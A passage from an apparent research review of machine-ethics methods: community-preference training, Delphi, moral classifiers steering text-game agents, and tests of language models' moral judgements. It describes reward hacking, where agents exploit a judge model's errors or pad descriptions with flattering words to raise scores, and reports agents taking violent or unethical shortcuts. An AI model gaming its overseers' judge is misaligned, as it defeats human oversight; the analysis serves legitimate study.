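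The test also covers only part of what DGRO is meant to do, which is to separate what a community accepts from what it rejects. Every comment in the Stanford dataset has a score of at least 2, so the pairs contain no comments that voters clearly disliked. The results show that density can help to tell a popular reply from a less popular one, but they don't show how well it detects a reply that the community would remove.

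Gerard and Volkova argue that the score reflects real preferences because it is more accurate where voters were more united. They reason that accuracy would not depend on agreement if density simply favoured a certain kind of reply. But it could, because if voters on a forum like thorough answers in a conventional style, a program that always picks the most conventional answer will also do best where the voters' preference is strongest.

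The researchers used the score to produce preference pairs for training a model. For each post, a program ranks candidate replies by density and marks the denser one as preferred, a choice people normally make. Direct preference optimization, a standard method, then trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other one. On the Stanford forums, models trained this way recovered a substantial part of the accuracy that the same models reached with real votes.

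The researchers then turned to communities that have no preference labels. These were support groups for people with eating disorders on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and Russian-language groups on the site VKontakte that document armed conflict. They treated upvotes, likes, replies, reposts and long threads as signs of acceptance. Some of these signs are ambiguous, because people also write long threads when they are arguing.

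Three language models compared the trained model's replies with those of rival methods for relevance and authenticity. DGRO won 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model and 60 to 66 per cent of those with a model shown a few examples from the community. The strongest rival was ordinary fine-tuning on the same community's text, which uses no preferences. The paper gives two conflicting win rates against this rival for the eating-disorder groups on Reddit. The rate is 58.8 per cent (p < 0.001) in the text but 53.8 per cent, plus or minus 3.1 points, in Table 3.

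The two figures cannot both be right. A win rate of 53.8 per cent with that margin corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, so the stronger claim in the text is consistent only with the figure given there. In the table, the win rate against fine-tuning on the other communities is 55 to 58 per cent. DGRO's new step therefore seems to help, but much less than the comparisons with weaker methods suggest.

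### When the accepted reply is the wrong one

Gerard and Volkova's evaluation rates replies for relevance and authenticity, not for whether they are good for the person who reads them. This matters a great deal in an eating-disorder group, where members might welcome advice on how to hide a missed meal. A model that gave such advice would sound authentic, and the evaluation would not mark it down. Human experts checked the language models' ratings on 200 of the examples, and the models agreed with the experts' majority 78 per cent of the time, but the experts applied the same two criteria.

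Some of the model's replies are kind and sensible. In one example, a person is about to binge, and the model suggests that they pause, breathe and consider what they need. Another example, which the researchers include as a failure, is more worrying. Someone had written that pharmacies were selling their own preparations of semaglutide, a drug people take to lose weight, and a real member replied that nobody could guarantee these were safe. Given two invented replies, the model ranked a definition of the keto diet, which described its aim as better health, above a supposed pharmacist's question about whether there was a shortage.

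Gerard and Volkova explain that both candidates were far from anything the community had accepted, so the ranking was close to random. That is probably correct, but the program still marked the diet as preferred and would have used the pair for training. A person labelling the pair could have rejected both replies, but the density score ranks one above the other unless they tie, and its formula has no term for harm.

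The objection is that what a community accepts may not be good, even for its own members. Gerard and Volkova agree, and present acceptance as a description of a group's practice, not as endorsement or consent. Organised voting could also distort the signal. They consider DGRO unsuitable for polarised or harmful communities and for use across a whole platform. They would use it only for analysis unless there is community consent, proper oversight and a way for people to seek redress. They think bad norms have to be corrected outside the method, by filtering the data or restricting the finished model.

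This is a good defence of the density score as a way to study how a community talks. It is less convincing for the training step, which uses the score to build a model that writes replies. A researcher can measure a group's habits without approving of them, but a person in distress who receives the model's reply gets the same advice whether or not the developers endorse it.

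## Training judge models and agents on the collected judgements

Density-guided response optimization trains a model to write what a community accepts. A judge model instead rates acts, and its ratings can guide an agent. The best known is Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

### How Delphi learned to judge

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from judgements in existing datasets. About 1.5 million of its 1.7 million examples came from *Social Chemistry 101* and 144,000 from *Moral Stories*. Another 28,000 came from Social Bias Frames, a collection of online posts labelled for offensive or prejudiced content, and 21,000 from ETHICS, a dataset of simple moral cases. *Scruples* was a fifth source, but the 2025 paper leaves it out.

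The 1.7 million examples come from far fewer human moral judgements. *Social Chemistry 101* has only 292,000 rules of thumb, and Jiang and colleagues used programs to turn each one into about five examples on average. A program could turn "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", for which the correct answer is "no, it is kind". Other programs combined acts with their circumstances, rephrased statements as questions, or varied the punctuation and capital letters.

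The resulting examples train Delphi to answer in two ways. In yes/no mode, which has 478,000 examples, it receives a statement such as "women cannot be scientists" and agrees or disagrees. In free-form mode, which has about 1.2 million, it receives a situation, classifies it as good, bad, or up to the individual, and adds a short phrase. For "driving your friend to the airport without bringing your license", the phrase is "it is irresponsible".

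The researchers started from Unicorn, a version of the language model T5-11B that had already learned to answer common-sense questions. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moral judgement often depends on common-sense knowledge. For example, someone has to know that live sockets are dangerous to see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch one with a coin. Training on the Norm Bank took about 72 hours.

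Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8 per cent is the share of 1,000 answers to unseen examples that a majority of three crowdworkers judged plausible. This is a fairly lenient test, because a rater who would have said "it's rude" may still accept "it's wrong" as plausible. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent with no examples in its prompt and 82.8 per cent with thirty, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent with none, but all of these models are now old.

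Delphi reached most of its accuracy with very little training data. Trained on only 0.1 per cent of the examples, fewer than 2,000, it scored 86.9 per cent on the researchers' automatic measure, compared with 93.2 per cent when trained on the full set. So much of what Delphi needed was already in the base model, though the other 99.9 per cent of the examples about halved the remaining errors.

Delphi handles added context much better than the Hokkaido word counts did. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested 259 situations built up from simple acts in this way. Each time they added a circumstance, Delphi's judgement moved in the same direction as people's, and it matched the size of the shift in 74.5 per cent of cases.

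### Delphi's mistakes and the attempts to fix them

By the time of *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, the public had sent Delphi more than four million queries online. Many were attempts to make it err. It misjudged "mass genocide for greater good", which pairs a terrible act with a pleasant-sounding purpose. People rarely make this mistake because they weigh the purpose against the harm, but a model trained on everyday situations has seen few acts on that scale. Delphi also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

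Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice more systematically by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them. The rate was 6.1 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about whether people enjoy these rights in practice, although the researchers counted all of it as bias.

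The researchers first addressed the problem by adding training data. They selected 78,131 queries from the public demo, many about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three workers check Delphi's answer to each. Training on the corrected answers produced Delphi+, which disagreed with 0.7 per cent of the rights statements. This method relies on somebody noticing a problem first, since the workers could correct only the kinds of query that the researchers had selected.

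Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. To judge "mass genocide for greater good", it rewords the phrase and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi rates each part. A second program applies ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill", by checking what the act would probably involve. The system then links judgements that ought to agree and looks for the set that breaks the fewest links. In this example, the bad ratings for genocide and killing outweigh the good rating for the purpose.

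Delphi-Hybrid did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on strongly charged queries from the demo and 2 per cent worse on the Norm Bank. Its main advantage is that a person can see which rule or part of the sentence led to a bad answer and change it.

Jiang and colleagues recommend using Delphi inside other systems, though they don't consider it ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. In one test, GPT-2, an early language model, proposed several ways to continue a story, and Delphi picked the most morally positive. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12 to 31 per cent higher for kindness, fairness and similar qualities than stories from the strongest alternatives, and the writing was no worse. After further training on just 100 examples, Delphi detected hate speech somewhat better than the models it was built on. Researchers have also used it to make chatbots safer and to steer agents in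 text games.

### From a children's comic to an agent's reward

One of the first judge models to steer an agent learned from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name labels the behaviour as proper or improper. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the names with pronouns. These labels are harvested judgements, though they come from a magazine's editors rather than a crowd.

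After training on half of the sentences, BERT classified 90.8 per cent of the rest correctly, compared with 81.8 per cent for twenty people. The model had probably learned some of the comic's conventions as well as its morals, because it had trained on hundreds of labelled strips and the people had not. It also did fairly well on other fiction, scoring 83 per cent on plot outlines and 85 per cent on science-fiction summaries, but Frazier and colleagues had kept only sentences on which nearly all their raters agreed. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020) used the same classifier to train a language model to describe bad behaviour less often.

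In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) connected the classifier to agents in three small text worlds. They use "normative" descriptively, to mean conforming to a particular society's norms. In Superhero World, the agent has to stop a bank robbery. It can do this faster by beating an informant and shooting the robber than by asking questions and talking the robber into surrendering. In Clerk World, the agent stamps forms in a post office and loses the reward for one form each time it stops to help somebody.

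The classifier gives each action two scores, *L*₊ for proper and *L*₋ for improper behaviour. The researchers' simplest method multiplies the reward from the game by the proper score:

*R* = *R*(game) × *L*₊

A second method multiplies the reward by the difference, *L*₊ − *L*₋, so that the reward for an improper action can become a penalty. A third, called policy shaping, leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies the agent's preference score for each action by the same difference, which changes how likely the agent is to choose that action.

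In Superhero World, an agent without the classifier learned the violent shortcut, while the agents with a modified reward almost always took the peaceful route. In Clerk World, the agents with a modified reward rarely helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the bonus for helping was too small to make up for the lost forms. The more basic problem is that their formula multiplies the game's reward by a moral score, so helping, which earns nothing in the game, still earns nothing. Policy shaping produced clerks that helped, but they scored only about 40 per cent of the best score any agent achieved.

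The policy-shaping formula, as written, can wrongly make an action more likely when the classifier rates it improper. The formula multiplies the agent's preference score for the action by the classifier's score, and if both are negative, the product is positive.

The classifier was also much less reliable in these worlds than in the comic. Its average scores for shooting the robbers were 0.324 for proper and 0.289 for improper, so it rated the shooting as slightly more proper than improper. For walking south the scores were 0.279 and 0.365. The agents' behaviour depended heavily on how the actions were worded. Al Nahian and colleagues trained agents on three sets of descriptions that crowdworkers had written in their own words, with the same actions and results in each set. With two sets the superhero strongly preferred peaceful actions, and with the third it mixed peaceful and violent ones.

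### Learning from ETHICS to play old computer games

ETHICS, a dataset that supplied part of Delphi's training data, makes more direct use of forum verdicts. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built it from more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and common-sense morality. The common-sense part has about 10,000 short scenarios written by paid workers and 11,000 long ones from a Reddit forum, each up to six paragraphs. The paper doesn't name the forum, but the description fits AITA. Delphi's developers used only the short scenarios.

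To label a long scenario, the researchers added up the upvotes of all comments that gave the same verdict. They kept the scenario if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent of them supported one side. This method combines commenters' verdicts with other users' approval, and it can hide disagreement among the commenters. Suppose one comment clears the scenario's author and gets 1,900 upvotes, while ten comments blame the author and get five each. The scenario passes with 97 per cent agreement, although ten of the eleven commenters blamed the author.

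The researchers wanted clear cases, so they also removed highly political and sexual posts and balanced the two labels. RoBERTa-large, the larger version of the model that Lourie and colleagues used, classified 90.4 per cent of ordinary test scenarios correctly. The researchers also made a harder test set by removing examples that two small models classified easily. RoBERTa-large scored 63.4 per cent on this set, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

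*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) then used this model to guide the moral choices of a game-playing agent. The study used 25 text adventures that the company Infocom published in the 1980s, in which players type commands such as "open door" and read what happens. Students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking where a player could do something good or bad. Each mark records whether the act affects the player or others and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Theft counts as 2 and murder as 3.

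The games often award points for bad behaviour. When human experts played them through, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral according to the annotations. An agent that learns only from points has no incentive to avoid such actions.

The agent in these experiments, CALM, uses a small language model to suggest commands and estimates a value *Q*(*c*, *a*) for each one. This is the total reward it expects after taking action *a* in situation *c*. Hendrycks and colleagues lowered the value of actions that the judge model rated immoral:

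*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − γ · 1[*f*(*a*) > τ]

Here *f*(*a*) is the judge's immorality score, and the bracketed term is 1 if that score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the penalty γ to 10 and τ to 0.39, at which the judge wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the actions that were not immoral. CALM chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*), so a penalty of 10 makes an action about 22,000 times less likely, which effectively bans it.

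The researchers also tried reward shaping, which subtracts 0.5 from the reward when the judge flags an action. The table shows the average harm to others per episode, weighted by seriousness, and the share of available points the agent earned.

| Method | Harm to others | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No judge model | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Ban on flagged actions | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty proportional to the judge's score, no threshold | 2.42 | 3.08% |
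| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping with the games' own labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban using the games' own labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human experts | 14.12 | 100% |

The ban reduced harm by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64 per cent, apparently because it divides the difference by the lower number instead of the higher one. The text also reports that harm fell in 23 games, but the individual results show 22. Two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction, so the typical game improved less than the average.

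Behaving more morally barely reduced the agents' scores, but they earned so few points that this is weak evidence that moral behaviour doesn't lower scores. They started from five different places in each game and got less than 4 per cent of the remaining points. Experts who finished the games did far more harm in total, and some of it was probably unavoidable, since a few puzzles reward harm. An agent good enough to reach those puzzles might have to choose between points and good behaviour much more often.

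The table also shows that the main weakness was the judge rather than the method of applying it. With perfect labels, the ban removed nearly all harm. The trained judge rated a randomly chosen immoral action as more immoral than a randomly chosen other action only 72.5 per cent of the time. This is partly because it received only the command, such as "I open door.", without the situation. Pulling a lever would therefore get the same score whether it saved somebody or drowned them.

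### Changing what the agent considers

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used Delphi once, to train the model that proposes actions for GALAD, their agent for the same games. That model is about a hundred times smaller than Delphi, which has 11 billion parameters and would have taken too much computation to run at every step of play. After training, the smaller model seldom proposes commands that Delphi rates bad.

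The small model learns from records of earlier play in other games, each pairing a situation *c* with the action *a* that somebody took. Ordinary training raises the probability of the recorded action by reducing −log P(*a* | *c*). GALAD reduces this instead:

λ (1 − P(bad | *c*, *a*)) × (−log P(*a* | *c*))

P(bad | *c*, *a*) is Delphi's estimate of the probability that the action is bad in that situation, and λ is a constant. If Delphi gives stealing a lamp a 90 per cent probability of being bad, that example has a tenth of the weight of one rated harmless. Delphi's estimate depends on the situation, unlike that of the judge in the earlier experiment.

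GALAD's average harm score was 1.26, 15 per cent lower than the 1.48 of the agent that bans flagged actions. These scores do not account for how serious the harm is and include harm to the agent itself, so they are not comparable with the table above. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report a 25 per cent reduction in harm per point of progress. GALAD also earned 4 per cent more points than the next best agent, but the absolute difference was small, at 3.76 per cent of the available points compared with 3.62.

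Adding more moral constraints to GALAD made it worse. Its harm score rose to 1.33 with a policy-shaping penalty and to 1.53 with reward shaping, which also cut its points by a third. The researchers blame the difficulty of pursuing two goals at once, though they also used a smaller version of Delphi for these additions. When they reversed the weights and trained the small model to prefer what Delphi rates as bad, the agent did more harm and earned slightly fewer points, so harmful behaviour brought no advantage at this level of skill.

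The labels that define harm are uncertain. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 marked moments from the games, with the fifteen turns before each. The workers agreed with the students' labels on whether the act was good or bad only 67 per cent of the time. The students had judged acts by their general type, so they always labelled breaking into a house as bad, while the workers knew what had led up to each act. The ban that used the games' own labels got a near-perfect score, but that score measures agreement with the students, which isn't quite the same as good behaviour.

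### Why an accurate judge can be a bad reward

A judge model's accuracy is an average over its test cases, but an agent's actions aren't a random sample of those cases, because the agent looks for whatever scores highest. A harmful shortcut that the judge wrongly approves may score higher than any harmless action. Researchers call the score an agent receives the proxy reward and what they care about the true reward. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking as behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

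Suppose, for example, that an agent has 1,000 plans that would achieve its goal, of which 900 are harmless and 100 harmful. The judge classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly, so it approves 855 harmless plans and 5 harmful ones. An agent that picked an approved plan at random would do harm 0.6 per cent of the time (5 in 860).

Now suppose that the harmful plans earn more than any of the harmless ones, and the agent takes the most profitable approved plan it finds. If it looks at 20 plans chosen at random, there is about a 10 per cent chance that they include one of the five misrated plans. If it looks at 200, the chance is 67 per cent, and if it looks at all 1,000, it is certain to choose a harmful one. The judge is equally accurate in every case, and the risk rises only because the agent searches more plans.

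A larger penalty wouldn't help here, because it applies only to plans that the judge flags. A stricter threshold would catch more harmful plans but also rule out more harmless ones, and in *Jiminy Cricket* the judge already banned a tenth of the harmless plans.

The same problem arises when the agent optimizes the judge's ratings directly. Each rating is the act's true value plus some error, so the acts with the highest ratings tend to be those that the judge overrates. For example, the Moral Choice Machine's score for harming people turned positive once the researchers added enough flattering adjectives about the victims. An agent that writes its own descriptions and receives the score as a reward could learn to add such adjectives, even though people are unlikely to do so by accident.

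Real errors are also less evenly spread than in the example. Judge models learn mostly from everyday situations, so they are likely to be worst at judging unusual acts, and a capable agent has more unusual acts to choose from. The harder ETHICS test gives some idea of how much the choice of cases matters. It leaves out the easy examples, and accuracy on it was 27 points lower, even though the remaining examples weren't selected to be ones this particular model gets wrong.

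This effect also occurs outside moral judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is an early attempt to measure it for models trained on human preferences. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reviews that and other work and concludes that reward hacking increases with stronger optimisation of an imperfect proxy. It also cites experiments in text games where agents trained to maximise reward often reached their goals by unethical means.

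One alternative is to keep a person as the judge. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that acts on explicit reasons, such as a duty to rescue somebody, and ranks them by priority. If it gets a case wrong, a human judge tells it which reason should have come first, and it applies that priority whenever the same morally relevant facts recur. This makes the agent's standards easy to inspect, but it requires the human supervision that harvesting judgements was supposed to avoid. Somebody also has to make sure that the agent recognises the relevant facts.

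### Training language models for moral judgement

Much recent work trains general-purpose language models to give reasons as well as verdicts. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict judgements. They did better when they first had to name the relevant moral foundation, such as care or fairness. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) also trains models to explain what is wrong with a reply and how a revised version corrects it.

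*Scruples* and ETHICS trained models on verdicts from the AITA forum in 2020, but few studies seem to have directly tested what happens when a current language model is fine-tuned on them. Researchers now mostly use the forum to test models, as *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* does. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests models on both AITA posts and items from the Norm Bank.

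One likely reason is that the models were already trained on the forum's posts, so a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* used a language model to rewrite AITA posts without the forum's typical wording, then asked it three times whether each one came from AITA. Only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten posts went unrecognised all three times. It is therefore unclear whether a current model would still learn much from training on verdicts, or how an agent built on such a model would behave.

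Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives rewards. *MoralReason* (2025) starts from 680 ambiguous scenarios and rewards a model both for reaching the decision that a given moral theory supports and for reasoning in that theory's terms. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) trains models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. One version of its reward is

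*R* = *R*(game) + β *R*(reasoning),

where β is 0.5 and another language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 4. Adding the moral score to the payoff avoids the problem in Clerk World, since a good action that earns nothing in the game can still earn a reward. But the researchers had not checked the scoring model against people's moral judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that rewards of this kind all depend in the end on human labels or on language models that imitate them.

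De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, removed the outside judge. They wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue better also learns to judge better. They extracted 156 dilemmas in which a character has two duties from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program confirmed that the character could fulfil either duty but not both, which ruled out an easy compromise. They then asked for an argument from each of five ethical traditions for every dilemma, which made 780 tasks.

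For each task, Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, wrote eight answers and compared every pair of them itself. It compared each pair twice, in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. The researchers converted the results into a strength *s* for each answer, using a formula in which the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* is

exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + ν exp(*s*ⱼ)).

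ν is greater than 1, which allows for ties. If ν were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. Training deducted from an answer's score for length, then made the answer more likely if its score was above the average of the other seven.

The model became more consistent. On ambiguous dilemmas from a separate test, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of cases before training and 6.6 per cent after. It also hedged much less when it gave advice. But its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. In conflicts, it sided with whichever party was telling the story about as often as before (44.0 per cent, compared with 45.3), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

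The self-judging seemed reliable when the researchers tested it separately. When the untrained model preferred the same human-written argument in a pair regardless of their order, it agreed with human raters 78.5 per cent of the time, rising to 93.3 per cent where the raters' preference was strongest. In training, though, the feature of an answer most closely associated with reward was the use of words such as "must" and "should", and these became much more common as the model learned to sound decisive.

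De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, once in each of three set-ups, though in all three it became more consistent without judging better. The fable test also counts only one moral as correct for each story, and readers might dispute that moral. Still, adding four worked examples to the untrained model's instructions made it even more consistent, with only 2.1 per cent of verdicts changing, and it then accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent of cases, up from 5.2 per cent. A model may therefore give consistent verdicts simply because it relies on what the user has told it.

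## What general-purpose language models already predict

The training text of a general-purpose language model already includes AITA threads, advice columns and many arguments about who was in the wrong. A researcher could therefore prompt such a model to predict moral judgements without first collecting them from online text. Whether this works depends on what the model has learned and whose judgements the researcher wants to predict.

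### How a model picks up moral judgements

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, compare a language model to a die with billions of sides, on which a more probable word takes up more sides. The model rolls the die, adds the word to the text, and repeats. Training adjusts the die so that words which followed in real text become more likely. For a passage of words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, it increases

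Σ log p(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁).

General-purpose language models are trained to predict each word of a passage from the words before it. In an AITA thread, some of those words are verdicts, such as "YTA" or "NTA". For the first verdict, training increases log p(verdict | story), which is also what researchers increase when they train a judge model on the forum. Ordinary training therefore includes the judge model's task among many others. Most moral language has no verdict codes, but models learn to predict it in the same way. After "she stole from her own grandmother, which was", the word "disgusting" is more likely than "generous".

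Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers to make highly rated answers more likely. This can change which of the absorbed opinions the model expresses. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues report in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* that GPT models tended to overrepresent the views of liberal, well-paid and highly educated people. Some models without this later training were closer to the views of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found differences between developers' models. Models in general rated disloyalty less severely than people did, and OpenAI's rated it especially mildly. Developers use much of the same public text, so later training is a plausible cause of these differences, but comparing finished models can't isolate its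 effect.

### Matching the average person

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 short scenarios from five psychology papers, such as yelling at a server or saving someone from being hit by a car. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. It also did better than Delphi, although Delphi had outperformed GPT-3 and GPT-4 in tests by Delphi's own developers. The researchers called their finding "just one anecdote" and noted some exceptions, such as coaches rooting for the opposing team, which people condemned but GPT-3.5 did not.

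A correlation this high can be easier to get than it sounds. Schröder and colleagues repeated the test with 30 of the scenarios and four models, and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. But on a scale from −4 to 4, people's average rating of each act was either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A program that scored every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would have had a correlation of about 0.99. The result shows that the models could tell good acts from bad ones in clear cases, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could tell which of two bad acts was worse.

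The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario so that its meaning changed a lot, and had different people rate the new versions.

| Original act and new version | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
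| Finding a briefcase and trying to locate its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, and the models' by 0.42 to 1.25. The correlation between people's ratings and the models' fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of that fall was to be expected, because people rated the new versions closer to the middle of the scale, where sorting acts into good and bad doesn't guarantee a high correlation. But the models clearly misread the examples of the prisoners and the beard. All four models are now old, and current ones may well detect such changes.

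In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 500 items from ETHICS, which three people had each labelled afresh. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the majority label on 88 to 89 per cent of items, about as often as any two annotators agreed with each other.

When annotators and models judged an everyday act wrong, they also chose reasons from a list of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two raters by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. The overlap averaged 0.42 between two annotators, 0.35 between an annotator and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. Machidon and colleagues conclude that models can reach the same judgements as people for different moral reasons. That is true, but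 people's reasons differ from one another's nearly as much. The similarity between the leading models is more striking, because asking three of them adds little variety.

### Where people disagree

Models tend to be overconfident where people are divided. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that leading Claude and GPT models came close to an even split much less often than people did. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller and older model, was closer to people in this respect, so more capable models don't necessarily match human uncertainty better.

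*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests this on AITA itself. Its final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. The researchers kept only YTA and NTA verdicts, which they treated as "unacceptable" and "acceptable". They defined consensus as the share of verdicts on the larger side, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. About 324 dilemmas fall in each fifth of that range.

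For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model for a verdict as many times as there were human verdicts. They then compared the two shares of "acceptable":

Δ = |P(people) − P(model)|

If 20 of 32 commenters accept what the author did and the model accepts it all 32 times, Δ is |0.625 − 1|, or 0.375. GPT models averaged about 0.25 and Claude models about 0.28. A panel drawing on all ten models tested reached 0.22.

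These scores are poor. Because the dilemmas are spread evenly over the consensus scale, two simple programs would also average about 0.25. One ignores the story and answers "acceptable" half the time, which works badly on near-unanimous dilemmas. The other always gives the majority verdict, which works badly on evenly split ones. The language models behaved more like the second program. They matched people well when consensus was above 0.9, but where commenters were almost evenly divided, Δ rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. In those cases even the best models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable". Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not help.

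The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did. The researchers sorted all the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions and 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 per cent of people's.

To narrow the gap, the researchers used the commenters' reasons to estimate how often people mention each value when they discuss a given topic, such as family or work. Before each answer, they drew a few values at random according to those frequencies, gave each a weight, and put them in the model's instructions. One answer might stress honesty and the next compassion. This reduced the average Δ from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas.

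When the researchers drew random instructions from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory in the same way, the match did not improve. This suggests that the detail in the commenters' reasons matters, since any random instructions might make answers more varied, which would help on divided dilemmas. The value frequencies came from the same dataset as the test, however, so the gain could be smaller on another forum or in another year.

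### Changing the wording or the procedure

A model's verdict can also depend on how someone tells the story and asks the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models on 2,939 AITA posts: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Another model rewrote each post in eleven ways. The researchers also varied the procedure on a smaller sample. The last three rows of the table come from 100 unaltered posts in that sample.

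| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (asking the same question again) | 8.3% |
| Removing a sentence, or changing or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a line meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story in the first or third person, without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system message, which sets up the conversation | 22.5% |
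| Giving the story with no instructions or set verdicts | 55.0% |

Trivial edits therefore changed verdicts no more often than asking the same question twice. Retelling the story changed more verdicts, which the researchers attributed to point of view. But the retellings also removed the forum's language. The first-person version, which kept the poster's point of view, still changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 per cent for the third-person version. Most of the effect may therefore come from losing the forum's style, which would make sense if the models had learned how AITA readers respond to AITA posts.

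Across all posts, adding a line in which the author defended their own behaviour unexpectedly made models slightly more likely to blame the author. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. A line reporting that other people thought the author had overreacted also increased blame, but a sensible judge might take that into account, since it is arguably evidence.

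The researchers conclude that procedure affects verdicts more than wording does. The comparison is uneven, though, because they chose the smaller sample so that four verdicts were equally common. Verdicts that blame everybody or nobody are rarer in the full set and change most easily, so the sample probably exaggerates the effect of procedure. The 55 per cent figure is also inflated because free advice is hard to classify as one of five verdicts, and two human annotators agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Even so, the share of answers that blamed the author alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent when the models had no instruction to judge, which is too large a drop to be mainly a labelling problem. Models built to reason at length were not much steadier, changing 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the procedure changed.

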